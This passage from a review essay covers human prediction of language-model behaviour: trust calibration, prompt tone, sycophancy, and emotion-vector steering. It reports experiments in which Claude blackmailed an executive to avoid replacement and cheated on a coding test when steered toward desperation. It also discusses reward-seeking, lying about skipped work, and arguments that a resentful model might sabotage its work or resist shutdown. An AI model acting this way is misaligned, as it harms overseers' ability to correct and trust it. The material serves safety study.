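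The evidence from real models is thin. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew in o3, which fits the hypothesis about varied training, but they compared stages of one run and didn't vary how diverse its tasks were. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated their method on published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such increase. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or the increase may be particular to o3. The direct test would be to predict how much reward-seeking copies of one model will show after training on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, then train each copy with the same amount of computing power and compare the results with the predictions.

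### Explanations and forecasts

Anyone who already knows a result can find a theory that fits it. Researchers proposed the toxic persona and the easier general solution as explanations after emergent misalignment had been observed, although they supported both with experiments. Inoculation prompting is the clearest case of a forecast, because researchers applied a known idea to new traits and the effect went in the direction they expected.

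*Teaching Claude Why* contains a weaker forecast. Kutasov and colleagues write that they expected training on documents about the constitution to work, and give three reasons, one based on their success with the advice data. They published the expectation together with the result, so readers can't verify that the expectation came first. The prediction about varied training is also a real forecast, but it still needs to be tested directly. Persona vectors come closest to what a developer wants, because she can use them to rank datasets before training on any.

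None of these forecasts gives a rate. A forecaster giving one would also need a baseline, and the natural one assumes that training changes nothing outside the situations in the data. That baseline would have been badly wrong for training on insecure code, but almost exactly right for Hacker Opus on requests with no visible grader.

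## How well people foresee what a model will do

Most people who use language models guess what a model will do next from the answers they have already seen, because they can't inspect the training data, read activations or pay for thousands of test runs. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, studied how users deal with answers that sound plausible but are false. Users' trust in a model depended on their expectations, past experience, knowledge of the subject and intuition, and on the stakes.

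### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. Its "human generalization function" gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after the person has seen its answer to a different question.

In one survey, people first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so they increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely to do so.

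People revised their estimates of how a model would perform in fairly regular ways. A fine-tuned copy of BERT predicted whether they would revise them with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. But models don't always fit the pattern people expect. Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about one player's position after two footballers swapped places, then got an almost identical question wrong.

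Vafa and colleagues use an example to show how a more capable model can leave people worse off. One model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each of the three types. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. Another user, impressed by the second model, gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the second user would have been better off using the weaker model as the first user did.

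To look for this effect in eight real models, the researchers scored each belief as

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the probability the person gives to a correct answer, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone who weighs wrong answers this way should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers rescaled the average score to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379, against 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca).

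The second result is weaker than it sounds. The beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think, and the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is tiny. The rescaling also removes most of the credit a model gets for making fewer mistakes. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trust a model on the questions it gets wrong, roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. So people were no better at spotting where the stronger model would fail, but they wouldn't necessarily encounter more failures by using it.

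### Human difficulty as a guide to errors

People often judge a pupil by which questions she gets wrong, since failing an easy one is a worse sign than failing a hard one. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people judge AI the same way. They gave 414 school maths problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and people 67%, but ChatGPT's success on a problem was uncorrelated with the problem's difficulty for people, measured by the share who got it wrong.

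Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

In a second experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether a human or the AI should attempt a problem, and saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans solved 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. With ten problems of each kind, this would solve about 14.4 of the 20, while the AI alone would solve 13.2. After 60 choices, 34% of participants still chose the AI for every problem when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

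*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. It tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting text, and found that how difficult people find a question generally predicted the models' errors well. The range of questions may explain the difference. Its addition problems ranged from one to 100 digits, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux used only school problems. Difficulty may predict errors less well over a narrower range, just as height predicts basketball skill much less well within a professional team than across a whole town.

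Even so, Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty low enough for the models to be relied on. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and it answered the easier ones almost perfectly only in science. Newer models also declined to answer less often and more often gave plausible but wrong answers instead. People who checked the outputs reliably caught errors only on easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

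These models are old, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering. But *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) still describes frontier models as "jagged", meaning expert at many hard tasks but unable to do some simple ones. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on models' activations to predict whether a model would solve a maths or coding problem before it wrote anything. The difficulty the probes measured was specific to each model and differed systematically from human judgements of difficulty.

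Users don't always judge a tool more harshly for errors on easy tasks than for errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as errors increased. But bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had seen ten results and a summary of the error rate, so they may have had less need to judge by difficulty than people who saw a single answer.

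### A hard problem solved, an easy one failed

Suppose a user watches a model solve a competition problem in geometry. She then asks it to count the fruit in 400 grocery orders, such as "12 apples and 9 pears, 3 of them a bit small". She reasons like this:

1. Only someone very good at maths could solve the geometry problem.
2. Someone very good at maths almost never gets such an easy sum wrong.
3. So the model will almost never get one wrong.

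Her reasoning fits the standard formula for capabilities, σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. If a is 1, θ is 4, and b is 3 for the geometry problem and −2 for the sum, the model would solve the geometry problem 73% of the time and the sum 99.8% of the time. She would therefore expect it to get the sum wrong about once in 400 tries.

Her mistake is using −2, the sum's difficulty for people. If this model tends to subtract the small pears, the sum's difficulty for the model might be 2. It would then get 12% of the totals wrong, or about 48, even though she was right about its ability.

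The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a similar problem, in which Oliver picks kiwis, five of which are smaller than average. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this added than on the original problems. Current models may well ignore the kiwis' size, but other irrelevant details could still mislead them.

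The inference works for people because nearly everyone who learns competition geometry already knows how to add. Users seem to carry this assumption over to machines. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. The user would have about a 96% chance of finding an error if she checked 25 of the totals herself, but she wouldn't find one by watching the model solve 25 more geometry problems.

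### What users infer from a model's wording

A user might instead judge an answer by how sure the model sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to its answers.

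The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, which may explain some of that overestimate, but not why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

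The researchers also had the models write explanations that began with phrases like "I am not sure" or "I am sure". In the cases where the phrase matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were more accurate, but their own answers to the questions were not, since people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

This approach also depends on how reliable the model's confidence is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models put more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's own. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers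 would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. Words like "likely" can also mislead, because chatbots and people attach different probabilities to them, as one of the researchers who compared the two explained in Fortune (2026).

### Whether experience helps

Someone who uses a model every day may never find out which of its answers were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. Participants answered science and logic questions, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for particular answers. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, which was about a question the participant felt unsure about, it always disagreed with the participant.

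In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, and the one that had always been wrong still persuaded 61%, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance. Without feedback, the assistant's track record didn't help participants at all. Across the experiments, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%.

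Longer use may reduce optimism. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), beginners worked either with language models or with only the internet. Between the second and eighth weeks, those using models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. These are changes in general opinion, and people who have learned that a model is less useful than they hoped may still not know which of its answers will be wrong.

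*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) examined about 27,000 conversations and found that fluent users refined their requests and checked the results, while novices tended to accept what they got. Checking may be hard to teach, though. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), demonstrations and extra time helped students write clearer prompts, but they still struggled to evaluate the output. Neither study scored users' forecasts of a model's errors, so they don't show whether training would improve those forecasts.

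### Human analogies for motives and abilities

If an assistant is a character learned from human writing, comparing it to a person might help users predict its motives. The comparison is only partly misleading about its abilities. How hard people find a task is a useful guide to model performance over a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a model will fail a particular easy one. A tool also doesn't have to resemble a person to be predictable. Anthis and colleagues point out that users know what to expect from calculators, which are nothing like people.

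There is less evidence about motives. Smolin and Wilder's experiment supports the ordinary habit of predicting actions from beliefs and goals, but their prompts mostly stated the goal, which a user usually has to guess. A model can also make the same choices as a person for different reasons. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models lacked the human tendency to become more or less sensitive to price as circumstances change, so an analogy with people that holds in one buying situation might fail in another.

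Users' guesses about a model's motives seem unreliable. Jones and colleagues asked participants why their assistant had been wrong. Those with the consistently wrong assistant rated "made errors" 5.7 out of 7 and "was instructed to mislead" 5.9. They had noticed that it was usually wrong, but they couldn't tell ignorance from deception. Telling them apart would help users predict later answers, because an ignorant assistant, unlike a deceptive one, should do better on questions it has the information to answer. Experts can misjudge motives too, as researchers did when emergent misalignment surprised them.

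Another experiment examined how people expect a model to play a "beauty contest" game, in which each player picks a number and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all choose zero. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people chose zero more often against language models than against other people. Of 11 players who chose zero against a model, six mentioned the models' ability to reason and four expected them to cooperate. The result doesn't show whether these expectations were correct.

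People can sometimes predict a system well even when they misunderstand how it works. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski et al. (2026) found that people generally predicted an algorithm better when they understood what it was designed to do. But 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time with an explanation that had little or nothing to do with the real one. The human analogy could likewise help people predict a model even if it is wrong. Researchers could test this with the agent that reads 300 letters by asking one group to think of it as an employee and another to think of it as a program, then having both predict its reports. If the analogy helps only with motives, the first group should better predict when the agent will lie about skipping letters, but not how often it will misread one.

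## Whether the findings tell people how to instruct and treat models

Someone who thinks of an AI agent as an employee may also try to manage it like one. She might say please, promise it a bonus, threaten to replace it, or take care not to upset it. Each of these habits has some research behind it, but a study can show that a model reacts to something without giving people a reason to change what they do. A finding supports advice only if it meets four conditions:

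- The user's action causes the change. People who write politely may also write more carefully, so a log in which polite users get better answers doesn't show that politeness helped. An experiment has to vary the tone and keep the rest of the request the same.
- The change is large enough to matter. It should exceed the ordinary variation between runs of one prompt, and be worth what it costs.
- It holds across tasks. A phrase that helps with multiple-choice physics may do nothing for a cover letter.
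- It survives the next model. A trick that exploits a quirk of one model may fail or backfire in its successor.

### Politeness, threats and rewards

Studies disagree on whether politeness helps or hurts a model's performance. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) reported that rude prompts often lowered performance and that moderate politeness usually worked best, though the best level varied by language and model. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that rude prompts did better in a test of 50 questions, each written in five tones. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) gives that test's scores as 80.8% for very polite prompts and 84.8% for very rude ones, a difference of two questions out of 50. The researchers who ran the test advised against building hostile interfaces to gain this improvement.

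*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reported a larger test, in which tone made almost no difference to GPT-4o's accuracy. The model answered 570 questions ten times in each tone. It averaged 88.6% correct with flattering prompts, 88.5% with very polite ones and 88.7% with polite ones. The ten runs with very polite prompts differed from one another by up to 2.1 points, about nine times the gap between the highest and lowest of these averages.

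In *No Universal Courtesy*, Kumar (2026) found bigger effects with 1,500 prompts in three languages. Polite prompts raised average response quality by up to 11%, but the effect varied by language and model. Both results could be right, because Kumar measured response quality while the GPT-4o test counted correct answers. A polite request might produce a fuller or friendlier reply without making it more likely to be correct.

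An average can also hide effects on single questions. For *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), researchers at the Wharton School asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question 100 times per wording, including one that said "Please" and one that said "I order". Average scores with these two wordings were about the same, apart from one comparison in GPT-4o mini, but the choice between them made a difference on some individual questions. Removing the prompt's formatting had a much larger effect on average scores, lowering GPT-4o's by about 9 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by about 12.

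Suppose "Please" raises a model's success rate on one question from 40% to 70% and lowers it on another from 70% to 40%. The average is 55% with or without "Please", so the finding doesn't help a user who doesn't know which kind of question she is asking. Some of the measured differences will also be due to chance. If a model's true success rate is 50% with both wordings, the measured difference after 100 runs of each has a standard error of about 7 points. Among 200 such questions, about ten would differ by 14 points or more by chance. Researchers can find the real effects by rerunning the questions with the largest differences.

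There is also little evidence for offering models money or threatening them with punishment. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's rating of its own motivation before a task with its performance on it. The table shows some of the results for Mistral 7B, a small model.

| Added to the prompt | Self-rating before the task | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.0 | 5.11 |
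| Encouragement | 88.1 | 5.10 |
| Offer of money | 85.0 | 5.01 |
| Threat of punishment | 86.4 | 4.99 |

The offer and the threat both raised the model's self-rating and lowered its performance by about 2%. The drops are statistically clear but too small to matter to most users. The ratings are more useful as a warning that self-reports are unreliable here too. A user who asked the model whether her threat had motivated it would have got a misleading answer.

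*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that encouraging phrases written by people raised accuracy by about 2%, while angry ones changed it by about 0.1%, but it treats the benefit of encouragement as uncertain. A plain request for effort may work better than an incentive. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, an appeal to try hard improved the models' work, but the prospect of an outcome they ranked highly did not.

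### Asking without giving an opinion

Advice on avoiding flattery has much better evidence. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements with the same content. For example, "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" became "I believe that couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times. Two language models scored the replies from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, which included flattery, excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement.

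Replies showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question, and 24 percentage points more when the user made a statement. They became more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain, from a bare statement to "I believe" to "I am convinced". They were also somewhat more sycophantic when the prompt used "I believe" than when it used "the user believes".

The researchers then tried to reduce the sycophancy that statements produce. In one condition, they told the model to reply "without being sycophantic". In another, the model rewrote the statement as a question and then answered it. In the last, a separate model rewrote the statement, and the answering model received only the question.

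Their statistical model gives each condition a coefficient on the log-odds scale. Subtracting two coefficients gives the change in the log-odds that a reply scores above any chosen level, so

factor by which the odds fall = e^(coefficient without the change − coefficient with it)

For the separate rewriter, this is e^(1.13 − (−0.55)) = e^1.68, or about 5.4. The last column below shows, for illustration, the result if half of the replies to unchanged statements score above the chosen level.

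| Treatment of the user's statement | Coefficient | Odds fall by a factor of | Replies above the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.13 | – | 50% |
| "Without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 1.9 | 35% |
| Same model rewrites it as a question | 0.16 | 2.6 | 27% |
| Separate model rewrites it as a question | −0.55 | 5.4 | 16% |

Because the prompts matched in content, the wording must have caused the difference. Part of the effect is close to automatic, since a model can't agree too readily with an opinion it wasn't given. The effect is still useful to someone who wants an answer that doesn't favour her own view. But the questions had no single correct answer, so the experiment didn't test whether the replies became more accurate. It also used invented prompts and single replies, and the median score over all conditions was 1 out of 15, so many replies contained little sycophancy to remove.

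The advice may become even less valuable with each new model, though it would be unlikely to do harm. GPT-5's coefficient was 1.56 below GPT-4o's, nearly as large a drop as the separate rewriter produced.

Rephrasing an opinion as a question isn't enough if the question still reveals the opinion. The title of *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) is a question that makes the user's hoped-for answer clear. *ELEPHANT* (2025) gives a subtler example, "How do I approach my difficult coworker?", which a model may answer without asking whether the coworker is difficult. Someone who wants a frank answer should probably describe what the coworker did without calling them difficult.

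Telling a model not to flatter is less dependable. The instruction helped in the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, but *SWAY* (2026) found that a similar one left sycophancy largely unchanged in many models and increased it in some. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus responded best, but they improved only partly. The benefit didn't hold across the two tasks, which differed in format. *SWAY* required a one-word answer, while Dubois and colleagues asked for 150 to 200 words.

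### Pressure and emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. They found a direction for each emotion in the model's activations on these stories, then steered the model along these directions in tests of misbehaviour.

In one test, the model, acting as an assistant, could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. In another test, the model had to write a program that added up lists of numbers faster than any honest solution could, but it could cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test data.

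| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The added directions were only 5% as large as the model's typical activations. These results show that an internal state resembling desperation can cause misbehaviour, but not that a harsh user produces that state.

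What a user writes can change the readings. The reading for "terrified" was higher when a user claimed to have taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the dose was 1,000 mg. But the model represents the speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, so an angry message doesn't necessarily make the Assistant angry. After a user called its last response "completely unhelpful", Claude began by thanking her for being direct. In eight conversations where a good reply called for a different mood from the user's, the reading for "loving" rose just before every reply.

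The readings also follow the current phrase more than any lasting mood. The model can look back at an earlier insult, but the researchers found no sign of a persistent state that would prolong the insult's effect through a long job, so the comparison with a stressed employee is misleading in this respect. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that emotion in animals reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's representations change its output without such a reorganisation.

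In the transcripts that Sofroniew and colleagues describe, the reading for "desperate" rose when tests kept failing, when a deadline was minutes away, and when the model had used up much of its token allowance. Because these are features of the task, a polite user who sets an impossible task might cause more cheating than a rude user who sets a feasible one. Researchers could test this by varying the user's tone and the task's feasibility separately. The model's own tone does little to reveal the problem, because when the researchers steered it towards desperation on the adding-up task, it cheated without sounding desperate.

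A more direct test put the emotion into the prompt. *Under Pressure* (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four tasks under eight kinds of emotional framing, with 20 runs of each. Under pressure, the model used the language of shortcuts in 11 runs and explicitly honest language in none. With a calm framing, it used shortcut language in no runs and explicitly honest language in seven. Pressure produced solutions overfitted to the visible tests in only three runs, compared with none under calm, which could be chance. The model passed all the hidden tests in only one run with the calm prompt, compared with nine with a threatening one. The framing clearly changed how the model wrote, but the evidence that it led to cheating is weak, and a model this small is a poor guide to current ones.

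Trying to put a model in a good mood could make it more sycophantic. Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" had this effect, and steering it away from them made it harsher. When steered towards "loving", Claude encouraged a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters, whereas it normally suggested ways to test the belief.

### Whether mistreated models would resent it

Marks and colleagues draw a further conclusion from the persona selection model, which is that developers have a practical reason to treat assistants well even if the assistants feel nothing. The argument runs as follows:

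1. A language model represents the Assistant as having many human traits.
2. People usually see themselves as deserving moral consideration, so the Assistant may see itself that way too, whether or not it does deserve it.
3. If the Assistant also believes that people have mistreated it, for instance by forcing it to do menial work, the language model may portray it as resentful.
4. A resentful character might take revenge, for example by sabotaging its developer's work.
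5. So people should generally treat the Assistant as if it had moral status.

The first premise has the most evidence, including the personas that researchers have found in models' activations. The second is plausible for a character built from human writing, though post-training could change how the Assistant sees itself. The third and fourth are much less certain. Mistreated characters in fiction also become fearful, obedient or forgiving, and a developer might train the Assistant to be patient. Marks and colleagues say only that these things could happen.

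Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is broader than the argument supports. Because models don't normally remember past conversations, a user's cruelty could affect the rest of one conversation, but a model's lasting belief that it is mistreated would have to come from training, saved notes or what people write about AI. The argument therefore gives developers more reason to act than it gives users.

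Marks and colleagues think that training assistants to deny having any moral status could backfire, because the language model might infer that the Assistant privately believes otherwise and has to lie. They would rather the model learn that the Assistant is genuinely comfortable with its work. They suggest adding new examples of AI characters to the training data and avoiding uses of AI systems that no plausible character would accept.

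Anthropic has also banned users from repeated cruelty to Claude "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. The ban, announced in October 2026, still allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that it took effect on 12 November and that Anthropic enforces it mainly by letting Claude end the conversation. When Anthropic first gave some models that ability in 2025, it described the move as a precaution with little downside in case their welfare matters, and said it was highly uncertain whether it does. That reason is moral and doesn't depend on whether abuse makes a model behave worse.

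Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the whole approach in *A warning about 'model welfare'*. He says AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He objects most to training on Claude's constitution, which tells Claude that its moral status is uncertain. He thinks a system that has learned it may be conscious will act as if it is entitled to freedoms and protections, and that people may be unable to control such a system if it is highly capable.

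Suleyman's conclusions differ from those of Marks and colleagues, but both want to keep AI systems from believing they are mistreated. Mint's *'Will have disastrous impact on humanity'* quotes his warning about AI systems that assume "their welfare and rights were under attack", which is close to the resentful Assistant in the third and fourth premises. Marks and colleagues propose treating the Assistant well and making sure it knows this, while Suleyman would keep speculation about an AI's inner life out of training and publish it separately for review. His proposal may be hard to carry out, since the human writing that models learn from contains the idea of a suffering machine anyway.

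Neither side has tested its prediction, but the method that Højmark and colleagues used for reward-seeking could be adapted to do so. Researchers could fine-tune four copies of one model on invented documents that say either that the model's welfare matters or that it doesn't, and either that people treat it well or that they treat it badly. The researchers would then measure how often each copy sabotaged its work or resisted shutdown. If Suleyman is right, both copies told that their welfare matters should do so more often, including the one told that it is treated well. If Marks and colleagues are right, this behavior should be concentrated in the copies told that they are treated badly, and telling a model that its welfare doesn't matter might not remove it.

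### Advice for users, businesses and developers

For individual users, the best-supported advice is to ask a neutral question before giving an opinion. Someone checking on the agent with the 300 letters would do better to ask "How many did you read in full?" than "You read them all, right?", though a log would be better evidence than either answer. Users can be polite for their own reasons without expecting better answers. When a conversation has drifted far from ordinary work, starting a new one is a reasonable precaution. None of this replaces checking the output, since users often misjudge what a model can do.

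A business has more options because it controls the system prompt and may run one job thousands of times. Effects on single questions can therefore be valuable to it, though they are useless to someone who asks once. It can try several wordings on its own task, keep the best one and repeat the test when it changes models. It can also have a separate model turn customers' statements into questions. Dubois and colleagues warn that this rewording might change what a customer meant, or withhold comfort from someone who needs it, so a company should not use it in services meant to give emotional support.

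Tone might also affect a company's bill, because providers charge by the token. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that prompts without polite wording led to longer outputs than polite ones. It estimated that switching all prompts from polite to non-polite would generate $369,000 in extra revenue a day. In the GPT-4o test, flattering prompts used only about 1.5% more tokens than very polite ones. A company can measure this on its own prompts at little cost.

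The work on emotion suggests that a business should also avoid giving agents impossible targets and should tell them that reporting a failure is acceptable. This advice fits what made the "desperate" reading rise, but it is an inference from steering experiments and a few transcripts. A company could test it by running the same difficult job with and without permission to report failure and comparing the number of false reports.

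The advice with the strongest evidence here is for developers, because they can change the model itself. Inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for a bad behaviour during training so that it doesn't spread, has worked for several traits and in two kinds of training. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest other measures with less evidence, such as monitoring for extreme readings of desperation while a model is in use. They also warn against simply penalising displays of negative emotion, because a model might learn to hide the state while still acting on it.
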